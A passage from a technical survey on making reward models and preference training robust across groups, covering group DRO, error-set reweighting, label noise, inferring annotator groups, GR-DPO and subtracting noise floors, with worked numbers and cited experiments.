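1. A small classifier, attached to the network that estimates future reward, gives each response a probability of belonging to each of two groups. Training adjusts the classifier to make the average rewards of the groups as different as possible.
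2. The language model trains to increase its average reward, minus a penalty for the variance between the groups.

The classifier also controls the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Responses that probably belong to the high-reward group get a stronger penalty, and the others get a weaker one.

The researchers used their method to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and asked people to compare its responses with those from standard reinforcement learning. The method won 38.7% of comparisons and lost 25.8% on harmful prompts, and won 37.1% and lost 20.2% on summaries. Most of the gain came from the groups. Without the groups, the method won 31.1% of comparisons and lost 30.1% on harmful prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

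These results provide little evidence about whether a reward model is fair or free of bias, because the groups separate high-reward responses from low-reward ones using the reward model's own scores. If the model scores padded answers too highly, they will end up in the high-reward group and look like successes.

The groups also change throughout training. This is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps producing new responses, but it could be a disadvantage with a fixed set of preference pairs. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues recomputed the error set on Waterbirds as the second model trained. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they did so every 10.

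### Mislabeled pairs

A high loss can mean that the model is wrong about a pair or that the label is wrong, and the loss alone does not show which. Suppose an annotator prefers a short, correct answer but clicks the wrong button. A good reward model gives the recorded choice a negative margin and a high loss. A model biased toward longer responses could give the same margin and loss to a correctly labeled pair in which the annotator preferred the shorter response.

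Mislabeled pairs can easily outnumber the pairs a developer is looking for. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs, 300 conflict with a hidden bias, and the first model misorders 90% of them. Of the other 9,700, 5% are mislabeled, and the model disagrees with 95% of those labels. The error set then contains 270 conflicting pairs and about 460 mislabeled ones, before counting the model's ordinary mistakes. Repeating the error set five times in the second model's training data mostly teaches that model to reproduce annotators' mistakes.

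In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped some of the Waterbirds training labels to measure the harm from label noise. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with true groups | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
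| POTER, their method | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

Group DRO had the correct group for every example and still lost 38 points, so better group inference would not solve this problem. POTER gives more weight to training examples whose embeddings closely match a small reference set from the minority groups, regardless of their loss. It compares each example only with reference examples that have the same label. A landbird mislabeled as a waterbird looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight.

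Flipping labels at random may even be too easy a test for preference data. An annotator who skims two answers and picks the longer one makes errors that consistently favor length. A reward model that judged those mislabeled pairs on their content would disagree with the recorded choices, and giving the pairs more weight would strengthen the length bias.

### The group labels that remain necessary

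*Just Train Twice* uses no group labels in its training data, but it needs them in a small validation set to decide when to stop the first model and how often to repeat the error set. These validation labels are essential. When Liu and Haghgoo's team chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity photos. Average-loss training has higher worst-group accuracy than this on both datasets.

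Jo and colleagues compared seven methods that train without group labels, including *Just Train Twice* and POTER, and all seven use group labels for validation. POTER also needs the validation set's ordinary labels to be correct, because it takes its reference examples from that set.

The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled examples worked as well as the full set, though worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. For a reward model, a developer might be able to label a few hundred pairs for sycophancy by hand instead of a hundred thousand. But someone still has to suspect sycophancy first, so these methods are better at saving labeling work than at discovering unsuspected biases.

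### Grouping annotators by their choices

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on choices from two simulated populations with different tastes. With equal numbers of users, accuracy was 66.8% for the first population and 70.4% for the second. When the first outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the first and 42.0% for the second.

One way to find the populations of annotators is to use a version of expectation-maximization, a general method for fitting models with hidden categories. It needs an identifier for each annotator but no other information about the annotators.

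1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, compute how probable each reward model makes that person's recorded choices. Assign the person to the model that makes them most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

In step 2, the probability of a person's choices is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, $\prod_i \sigma(m_i)$. Suppose one model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.34 and 0.06, so the person joins the first model's group.

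Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, split evenly between two populations. After four rounds, every user was in the correct group. Their full method then trains a language model to serve the worst-off group, but the assignments could also be used as group labels for group DRO.

Real annotators will be harder to sort. Suppose two populations disagree about every pair, and people follow their own population's taste 70% of the time. Even with perfect reward models, sorting people by one choice puts them in the wrong group 30% of the time. The error rate falls to 16% with five choices and 3% with 19, which is about the average per person in the *PEBS* data. But if the populations disagree about only a quarter of the pairs, only about five of the 19 choices help identify the group, and the error rate is back to 16%. The developer must also guess the number of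 groups, and a poor starting point can lead to a poor final grouping.

### A vector for each person

People's tastes may not fall into a few distinct types. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each person with a vector $z$ instead of a group. One network, the encoder, reads several of a person's choices and produces a probability distribution $q(z)$ over vectors. The reward model then scores a response using the prompt, the response and $z$. Training maximizes

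$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term improves predictions of the person's choices. The second keeps $q$ close to a fixed distribution $p$, which limits how much the vector can encode about any one person.

On a dataset with two simulated users, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, a Llama 2 reward model of this kind reached 76.4% accuracy, while an ordinary one reached 47.2%. This comparison favors the method because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so a model that gave both users the same scores could do little better than chance. With four simulated users and the smaller GPT-2, the accuracies were 61.5% and 53.5%.

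Group DRO needs groups, which a developer could form by clustering the vectors. In a plot of the two-user data, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each user type.

### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, do without annotator identifiers. Their model has $K$ scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model, and a small network called a router that reads the prompt and gives each head a weight $f_k(x)$. The modeled probability of a choice is

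$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma(m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the margin according to head $k$. A penalty discourages the router from relying on a single head. In a second stage, the router trains on a few examples that include a description of what the user wants, 50 for each attribute in their experiments.

In two of the datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, the subpopulations correspond to attributes on which each response is rated, such as clarity or humor, rather than to groups of people. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings for each attribute into separate choices and mixed them together, so the same two responses can appear twice with opposite labels. The heads learned to specialize, and on RPR the full method averaged 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single scoring head and 78.4% for a mixture whose weights ignored the prompt. But when trained on a large collection of existing preference datasets,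 the single head scored 80.0% on RPR, and the full method improved on this by only one point.

A prompt-dependent mixture could supply groups of pairs for group DRO by assigning each pair to the head that best explains it. Those groups would be harder to interpret than groups of people, because training depends only on the weighted sum of the heads' probabilities. For example, a single head that gives a choice a probability of 0.80 fits it exactly as well as two heads with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that give it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.04.

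### What one choice per person cannot show

The same ambiguity arises in the data themselves. Suppose 1,000 people each compare responses A and B once, and 800 choose A. There are at least three explanations:

- Everyone has the same mild preference for A, with a margin of 1.39, and chooses it 80% of the time.
- Two populations hold firm, opposite views, and 80% of people belong to the one that prefers A.
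- 60% of people prefer A, and 40% have no preference and choose at random because the form has no option for a tie.

More annotators will not help distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict 80% at any sample size. But they require different training. If everyone is 80% sure, there is no minority to protect and a margin of 1.39 is correct. If the populations are opposed, average-loss training still gives a margin of 1.39, while worst-group training gives 0.

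Even with a third response C, the failure of a single Bradley–Terry model to fit the comparisons doesn't show that there are two populations. If 80% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits 80 to 20. The model cannot reproduce these splits, because margins of 1.39 between A and B and between B and C imply that 94% prefer A to C. But one population that ranks the responses A, B, C and clicks the wrong button 20% of the time would produce the same splits.

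Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study DPO when group labels are missing. According to the summary in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that binary choices can mix the preferences of different subpopulations so that they cannot be separated without additional structure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by a forced choice, or both.

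A second choice from each person separates the explanations. Suppose each person now judges two pairs that raise the same issue, such as whether to give more detail:

| Explanation | Chooses detail twice | Chooses it once | Never chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population, 80% sure | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Two opposed populations | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% with no preference | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Detail is preferred in 80% of choices in every row, but the rows differ in the pattern of each person's choices. To see this difference, the developer must know which choices came from the same person, which is another reason to record an anonymous identifier. The two pairs should also use different prompts, because someone who sees the same question twice may repeat their first answer from memory.

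Chidambaram and colleagues argue for collecting ternary preferences, in which each person ranks three responses. Each ranking contains three pairwise choices by the same person, so it provides repeated choices even if nobody answers a second question. Allowing ties would also show which people have no preference.

Response time is another possible signal. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard model of decisions in which people choose faster when their preference is stronger. In that model, someone with a preference margin of 1.39 takes more than twice as long on average as someone with a margin of 5. Slow choices would then suggest one unsure population, and fast choices on both sides would suggest two opposed ones. Sun and colleagues did not test this use, but they found that adding response times helped a model predict new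 people's food choices, raising accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from each group of newcomers. With text, a slow choice may reflect the time needed to read long responses rather than doubt.

Training is still difficult when the populations are known. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, feedback from every user type is sufficient to learn the best shared language model, but that no loss that trains the language model directly can do this while using data efficiently. One loss in the paper that does learn the best shared model leaves out every comparison on which the types disagree.

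### Clustering embeddings

K-means is the least demanding way to produce groups. A language model converts each prompt into a vector, called an embedding. The algorithm picks $K$ starting centers, assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. This requires no annotator identifiers, no initial reward model and no labels of any kind.

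The clusters usually correspond to topics, such as cooking or Python, because topic accounts for much of the difference between prompts, so they can stand in for missing domain labels. But a prompt's embedding contains no information about which response won. Prompts about the same recipe fall in the same cluster even if they come from annotators with opposite tastes, and that cluster can contain both length-aligned and length-conflicting pairs. If every cluster has the same mix of aligned and conflicting pairs, reweighting the clusters cannot change the overall mix.

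Subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's gives a vector that depends on the choice, since reversing the choice flips its sign. Clustering these vectors could in principle separate aligned pairs from conflicting ones. But two responses differ in many ways besides length, and nothing in K-means favors length over differences in subject matter that are irrelevant to the model's errors.

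### Checking inferred groups

K-means and expectation-maximization return as many groups as the developer asks for, whether or not any exist. A simple test is to run the method again from a different starting point. If two runs with two groups each assign only slightly more than half of the annotators to the same group, after matching up the group names, the groups mostly depend on the starting point.

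For annotator groups, a stronger test is to hide half of each person's choices, infer the groups from the other half, and check whether each group's reward model predicts its members' hidden choices better than one shared model does. It helps to repeat the test with the annotator identifiers shuffled, so that each supposed person is a random mix of different people's choices. Any improvement that remains after shuffling cannot come from differences between people.

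Groups built from a model's errors need to be checked for mislabeled pairs. A developer can send 200 pairs from the error set to several new annotators without showing them the original choice. If most of them agree with the original annotator on a pair, the model was probably wrong. If most agree with the model, the original label was probably wrong, and the pair should not get more weight. An even split suggests that the two responses are close in quality or that annotators' tastes differ.

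The developer can also try to predict which pairs are in the error set from a few measurable features, such as the difference in length, the amount of formatting and the prompt's domain. A small decision tree is enough, provided the developer tests it on held-out pairs. If the tree shows that most errors occur when the preferred response is much shorter, the developer can drop the inferred groups and group pairs by length instead. If the tree does no better than chance, the errors may be noise or may follow a pattern that the features don't capture. Reading fifty of the pairs is then a reasonable next step.

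## Training on the worst group step by step

If every preference pair has a group label, a developer can train the reward model to minimize its highest group loss. The obvious method is to find the group with the highest loss, train on it for one step, and repeat. Sagawa and colleagues observed that an earlier algorithm of this kind was unstable, and noise in the batches is a likely reason. Suppose two groups have true losses of 0.55 and 0.90, the losses of single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8, and each batch contains eight pairs from each group. In about 19% of batches, the group with the lower true loss will show the higher loss, and training will switch to it. Sagawa's team instead gave every group a weight and changed the weights gradually.

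### One update

The weights $q_1, \dots, q_K$ start out equal and always add up to 1. For a reward model with parameters $\theta$, each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample some preference pairs from each group and compute the margin $m_i$ of each pair.
2. Compute each group's mean Bradley–Terry loss, $L_g = \frac{1}{b_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log\sigma(m_i)$, where $b_g$ is the number of pairs from group $g$ in the batch.
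3. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$. The number $\eta$ is the weight step size.
4. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta L_g$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Here is one update of the weights for three groups, with a step size of 1:

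| Group | Old weight | Loss | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.262 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.55 | 1.73 | 0.305 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.433 |

Every multiplier is above 1, but the weights of A and B fall because C's weight grows faster and the weights must sum to 1. If the losses never changed, C's weight would be 0.536 after two updates and 0.964 after ten. In practice, the extra weight should reduce C's loss, and C's weight stops growing relative to the others once its loss is no higher than theirs.

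Within a group, the gradient step weights pairs much as average-loss training does. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so a pair's influence on the parameters is proportional to $q_g\,\sigma(-m_i)$, and group DRO changes only the factor $q_g$. After the update above, the product is 0.32 for a pair in C with a margin of −1 and 0.03 for a pair in A with a margin of 2.

All this adds little to the running time, because computing the losses and gradients takes most of it. Sagawa and colleagues measured a difference of less than 5% from ordinary training.

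### The weight step size

After $t$ updates, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of the step size $\eta$ times the sum of its past losses. If C's loss stays 0.5 above A's, C's weight reaches 2.7 times A's after two updates with $\eta = 1$, but only after 200 updates with $\eta = 0.01$. A large step size therefore makes the weights follow the noise in individual batches, while a small one may barely change them in a short run. One pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 156 updates, and with $\eta = 0.01$ C's weight would end at only 2.2 times A's.

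A step size that works well for one loss can be useless for another. Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 with the DPO loss in small synthetic tests. In an experiment with a language model, they used 0.0000005 because the squared loss there starts at 2,500 for each pair.

The sum of past losses also makes the weights slow to shift when a different group becomes the worst. Suppose C's loss is 0.35 above B's for 1,000 updates, and then B's loss becomes 0.1 higher than C's. B's weight takes another 3,500 updates to catch up with C's. Changing the step size does not shorten this delay, since it scales C's lead and B's gains equally.

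### Batches and missing groups

A developer can fill each batch with equal numbers of pairs from every group, or sample pairs in proportion to group size. Equal numbers give a usable estimate of every group's loss, but training repeats the pairs in small groups more often. With groups of 5,000 and 500 pairs, the model goes through the small group ten times for each pass over the large one, so it is more likely to memorize the small group's pairs.

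Proportional sampling needs a correction for group size. Ramesh and colleagues draw one pair at a time and multiply its loss and gradient by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the pair's group. A group with 10% of the data is drawn one time in ten and counts ten times as much, so on average it contributes its mean loss. This correction makes the updates noisy. With a weight step size of 0.1, a single pair from this group with a margin of −2 multiplies the group's weight by 8.4. Batches with equal numbers of pairs from every group don't need the correction, and using both gives small groups too much weight. Sagawa and colleagues propose a different size adjustment, which raises the losses of small groups to account for overfitting.

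Small groups can also be missing from a batch. In the imaginary dataset with two biases, 114 of the 10,000 pairs conflict on both length and sycophancy, and a random batch of 64 contains none of them 48% of the time. If the code records a missing group's loss as zero, a true loss of 0.90 averages 0.47. The group then looks easier than one with a loss of 0.55 that appears in every batch, so the hardest group loses weight because it is rare.

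Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, propose an algorithm for training steps that cover only $r$ of the $K$ groups. It picks one group according to the current weights and the other $r-1$ at random. Group $g$ therefore appears with probability

$$q_g + (1-q_g)\,\frac{r-1}{K-1}$$

and the algorithm divides what it observes for the group by this probability. With five groups, two of them in each step, a group with a weight of 0.1 appears 32.5% of the time, so each appearance counts about 3.1 times. When a step covers only one group, the algorithm adds a small constant to the probability, because dividing by a tiny weight would produce enormous corrections.

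For convex losses, Bai and Yu's team prove that after $t$ steps the error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{K \log K/(rt)}$. Covering five groups per step instead of one therefore reaches the same bound in a fifth of the steps, with the same total number of samples. The proof assumes losses between 0 and 1, but the Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit, so a developer would have to cap or rescale it.

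### Fixed weights and subsampling

Two other methods take less compute and don't use adaptive weights. Inverse-size weighting gives every group the same total weight throughout training, usually by sampling the groups equally often. Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. With 6,000 length-aligned and 4,000 length-conflicting pairs, inverse-size weighting gives each aligned pair a weight of 0.83 and each conflicting pair a weight of 1.25, while subsampling discards 2,000 aligned pairs.

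In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods on four classification tasks. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Task | Average-loss training | Inverse-size weighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
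|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Hair color in celebrity photos | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best average only because of the contradiction task. On the other three tasks, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the differences among the methods that use group labels are within the noise. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached the highest score in the table using 224 of the 4,795 training pictures.

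For average-loss training on the celebrity photos, Sagawa and colleagues reported 47.8%, while Idrissi's team got 79.7% after a wider search of the settings. Group DRO scored about the same in both papers, so a large part of its original advantage on this task came from a weak baseline. Any study that reports a gain from group DRO on a reward model should tune its baseline just as carefully.

Like *Just Train Twice*, these methods need group labels for validation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 17.2 for inverse-size weighting.

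The choice of groups can matter more than the choice between these methods. In their later experiments, Alloula and colleagues found that a poor grouping did harm under both group DRO and resampling.

### When adaptive weights help

The contradiction task shows where balancing can go wrong. Its six groups combine three labels with the presence or absence of words like "never". Sentences with such a word make up 7% of the training data, but equal group weights give them half of the total weight. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this is too strong a correction for a mild shortcut, and that group DRO does better because it can learn weights in between. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that inverse-size weighting scored 64.8% on this task, below average-loss training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

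Sagawa's team proved that when the loss is convex, the worst-group solution is one of the minimizers of the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. But finding those weights requires solving the worst-group problem first. Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. In the team's example with two data points, the best possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0, because each weighted solution is good for one point and bad for the other.

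Fixed weights based on group size also don't account for difficulty. If two groups have 5,000 pairs each and losses of 0.40 and 0.90, inverse-size weighting and subsampling both leave the two groups equally weighted.

Balancing is a better starting point for length bias than these failures suggest, because the groups are usually not very unequal in size. If people chose the longer response in 63% of pairs, subsampling still keeps about three-quarters of the data. Equal weights also make length useless as a predictor of the choice. If the conflicting pairs still have a higher loss with equal weights, group DRO will raise their weight above one half. Length then predicts the choice in the opposite direction, and the model can lower its worst-group loss by favoring short responses. This is right if future data might consist mostly of conflicting pairs, but bad if the developer only wanted the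 model to ignore length.

Subsampling becomes wasteful with many groups. In the imaginary dataset with nine cells for length and sycophancy, the smallest cell has 30 pairs, so subsampling would keep 270 of the 10,000.

A sensible first step is to try subsampling or inverse-size weighting and then compare the groups' losses on held-out pairs. If the losses are close, adaptive weights can add little. If one group's loss is still much higher even though the group has as much weight as the others, the developer should check whether its labels are noisier, since more weight will not fix noisy labels. If they are not, group DRO is worth trying.

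### Group robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues brought these adaptive weights to preference data with GR-DPO. DPO compares the language model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and treats a response as having a high reward if training has made it more likely. For a pair from group $g$, the margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_g)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_g)}\right]$$

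The loss and the update of the group weights keep the same form when this margin replaces the reward model's.

Here $x_g$ is the prompt with the group written into it, for example as a country name. In standard group DRO, the model does not receive the group label, so it has to use one rule for everyone. With $x_g$, the model can fit each group's preferences separately, so the weights no longer have to balance opposite preferences, but they still matter for groups that are small or hard to learn.

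The same approach cannot work for groups defined by a bias. Whether a pair is aligned or conflicting on length depends on which response the person preferred. In training, a model given this label and the two lengths could infer the preferred response from them, and a new pair would have no such label.

The theoretical guarantee for GR-DPO covers log-linear models, in which training changes only the last layer of the language model. The loss is then convex, and the average of the parameters over $T$ steps has an expected worst-group loss within a constant times $T^{-1/2}$ of the best possible. Halving the bound on the error takes four times as many steps. The constant grows as the smallest group shrinks, so the same bound takes 25 times as many steps if that group has 1% of the data instead of 25%. Sagawa and colleagues had proved the same rate for group DRO with convex losses. Their result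 would also cover a reward model that trains only its final linear layer, because the margin is linear in that layer's weights. Neither proof applies when training changes the whole network.

Ramesh's team first tested the method on simulated preferences, with eight possible responses to each prompt, 300 preference pairs and two groups with different tastes. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with DPO under inverse-size weighting, over 20 random seeds. They also tried GR-IPO, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that discourages extreme margins. The results depended on how the groups differed:

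- When the groups had 80% and 20% of the data but were equally hard, GR-DPO was only slightly better than inverse-size weighting. In one version of the test, GR-IPO and inverse-size weighting performed identically.
- When the groups were the same size but one had to choose between very similar responses, inverse-size weighting had no effect, and GR-DPO reached a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO.
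- When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, the adaptive weights had their clearest advantage.

In two versions of the test, however, GR-IPO had a higher reward error than ordinary IPO despite a lower worst-group loss. Reward error measures how much reward is lost when the model picks the wrong response. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting. A lower worst-group loss is therefore not enough to show that the worst-off group gets better responses.

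The test with a real language model used Gemma-2B and international opinion surveys. The groups were Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt asked how people in one country would answer a multiple-choice question, and each response was the letter of an answer. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected one was another answer picked at random, so the data contain no human comparisons of chatbot responses.

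This experiment compared GR-IPO with ordinary IPO and did not include GR-DPO. Over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and the five countries' losses were closer together. In Ramesh and colleagues' plots, the worst country's accuracy is roughly 70% to 75%, and the gain seems to be a few points at most. The gain is also uncertain because the test set, a tenth of the data, has only about 57 questions for Egypt, where an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 6 points.

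GR-IPO raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, where the model had been least accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, two of the three largest groups. Inverse-size weighting would have reduced the weight of both, but the language model test did not include it, so we don't know how much worse it would have done.

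### Newer ways to set the weights

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *STaR-DRO* that standard group DRO can make a model worse when data are scarce and group sizes are very uneven. They fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine types of communication, which served as the groups. The training set had only 1,268 sentences, and the number of annotations per type across the whole dataset ranged from 26 to 930. On the three smaller models, group DRO lowered the F1 score for the nine types by 1.9 points on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. F1 penalizes both missed and false labels.

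Their method makes three changes to the weights:

- It uses a running average of each group's loss, so one unlucky batch has little effect.
- It replaces the exponential update with one that can set a weight to exactly zero, which concentrates the extra weight on groups that stay hard.
- It turns the weights into multipliers that never fall below 1 and cannot exceed a fixed limit. In the worked example, standard group DRO multiplies the influence of groups A, B and C by 0.79, 0.91 and 1.30 relative to equal weights. Under a rule of this kind, A and B would stay at 1.

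With these changes, the score rose on average by 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning for the nine types and by 2.2 points for their 38 subtypes. The average group loss on validation data was 21% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 15% lower than with standard group DRO. Because of the multipliers, the method no longer minimizes the highest group loss exactly, and in effect it blends that aim with average performance. This is probably a good tradeoff for a reward model with a few rare and noisy groups, but the evidence comes from labeling clinical text.

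Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, address a different shortage, that of group labels. They put the weights on individual training examples that have no group labels, and use a small labeled set to decide what the weights should be. First they train a network in the ordinary way and freeze everything except its last layer. Then they repeat three steps:

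1. Retrain the last layer on the weighted examples.
2. Measure the loss of each group in the small labeled set, and give more weight to the groups on which the model does badly.
3. Estimate how a little more weight on each training example would change those losses, and raise the weights of the examples that would reduce them.

The estimate in the third step is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

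where $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on the labeled set, $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example should help. The matrix would be far too large for a whole network, but it is manageable for a single layer.

In Qiao and Wu's experiments with classifiers, this method improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 point over the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. It looks well suited to reward models, which already have a linear last layer. It would fail if the frozen layers had learned nothing better than the shortcut.

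Other recent work keeps the group weights and changes what they apply to. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a language model to reason, using bins of prompts sorted by difficulty as the groups. *TPO* adds two more worst cases within each group of preference pairs. One allows the probability of each recorded preference to shift, and the other allows small changes to the numerical representation of the prompt. These additions require the developer to choose more settings.

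### Reward models and bias-defined groups

Weighting groups in a reward model's loss is older than GR-DPO. According to Ramesh and colleagues, Yuntao Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 when they trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Their reward model loss had a parameter $\lambda$ that set the importance of one kind of data relative to the other. This method is related to group DRO, but it is closer to fixed weighting than to an adaptive method because a developer chooses $\lambda$ instead of updating it from the group losses.

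No published study appears to train an explicit reward model by group DRO on groups defined by a bias such as length or sycophancy. Several studies come close. GR-DPO has an implicit reward, and its language model test used countries as groups. Chakraborty's and Zheng's teams applied their group objectives to the language model, not to the reward model. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes reward estimation robust, but it uses a general DRO method instead of group weights.

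The case for the missing combination therefore rests mostly on results from classifiers, and preference data could behave differently. Verhoeven and colleagues give one reason for caution. They trained models on many random subsets of the data, so they could compare the results on each pair when it was in the training set and when it was held out. The models did well on unseen pairs when the preferred response was the longer or more complex one, but when it was shorter, they often got the pair right only after training on it. On PRISM, the pairs with the largest difference between trained and held-out results had very brief preferred responses, some only one word.

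Group DRO sets group weights using training losses, so memorization could distort them. If a reward model memorizes its length-conflicting pairs, their loss falls and the algorithm stops raising their weight, even though the model still favors longer responses in new pairs. A simple safeguard is to hold out some pairs from each group and use their losses to update the weights, while the gradient steps use only the remaining pairs. The developer then needs a third set of pairs for the final test, because the held-out pairs have already influenced training through the weights.

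An experiment to fill the gap would require few resources. A researcher could group an existing preference dataset by length, train the same reward model with average loss, subsampling, inverse-size weighting and group DRO, tune all four equally, and compare their accuracy on held-out conflicting pairs.

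## How much the worst group should count

Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss. This is useful only if more training can lower that loss without doing comparable harm elsewhere. If the group's labels are noisy, there may be nothing left to learn. If two groups prefer opposite responses to the same prompt, a shared reward model can lower one group's loss only by raising the other's.

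### Noise that training cannot remove

Suppose 95% of the labels in group A mark the better response and the other 5% are slips. In group B, where the questions are harder, only 65% of the labels mark the better response. The best possible reward model predicts the labels with exactly this confidence, which takes margins of 2.94 and 0.62. If a share $p$ of the labels are right, its expected loss is

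$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The noise floor is 0.20 for group A and 0.65 for group B. No reward model can go below these values on new pairs, because nothing in a pair shows whether its label is a mistake.

Group DRO keeps moving weight to group B anyway. With both losses at their floors and a weight step size of 0.01, B's weight is 89 times A's after 1,000 updates. This does harm when the model can still improve on group A. If A's loss is 0.40, twice its floor, and B's is at its floor, the model can improve only on A, but B still gets the weight because its loss is higher. The model can then reduce B's training loss only by memorizing its wrong labels.

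He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, produced this failure in image models that learned several tasks at once. They replaced some of one task's training labels with random ones. Group DRO shifted weight to the noisy task, and accuracy on the clean tasks fell as the noise increased. Updating the weights from held-out pairs guards against memorization but does not solve this problem, because label noise imposes the same minimum loss on held-out pairs from a noisy group. The paper also reports that a different weighting method, used with a validation set free of label noise, still gave the noisy task too much weight.

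### Subtracting the noise floor

The remedy follows from splitting the loss in two. If the model predicts a label with probability $q = \sigma(m)$ and the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \left[p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the excess loss, the part that training can remove. It is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. A developer can minimize the highest excess loss, $\max_g\,[L_g - L_g^*]$, where $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss attainable on group $g$. In the example, A has an excess loss of 0.20 and B has none, so the weight moves to A.

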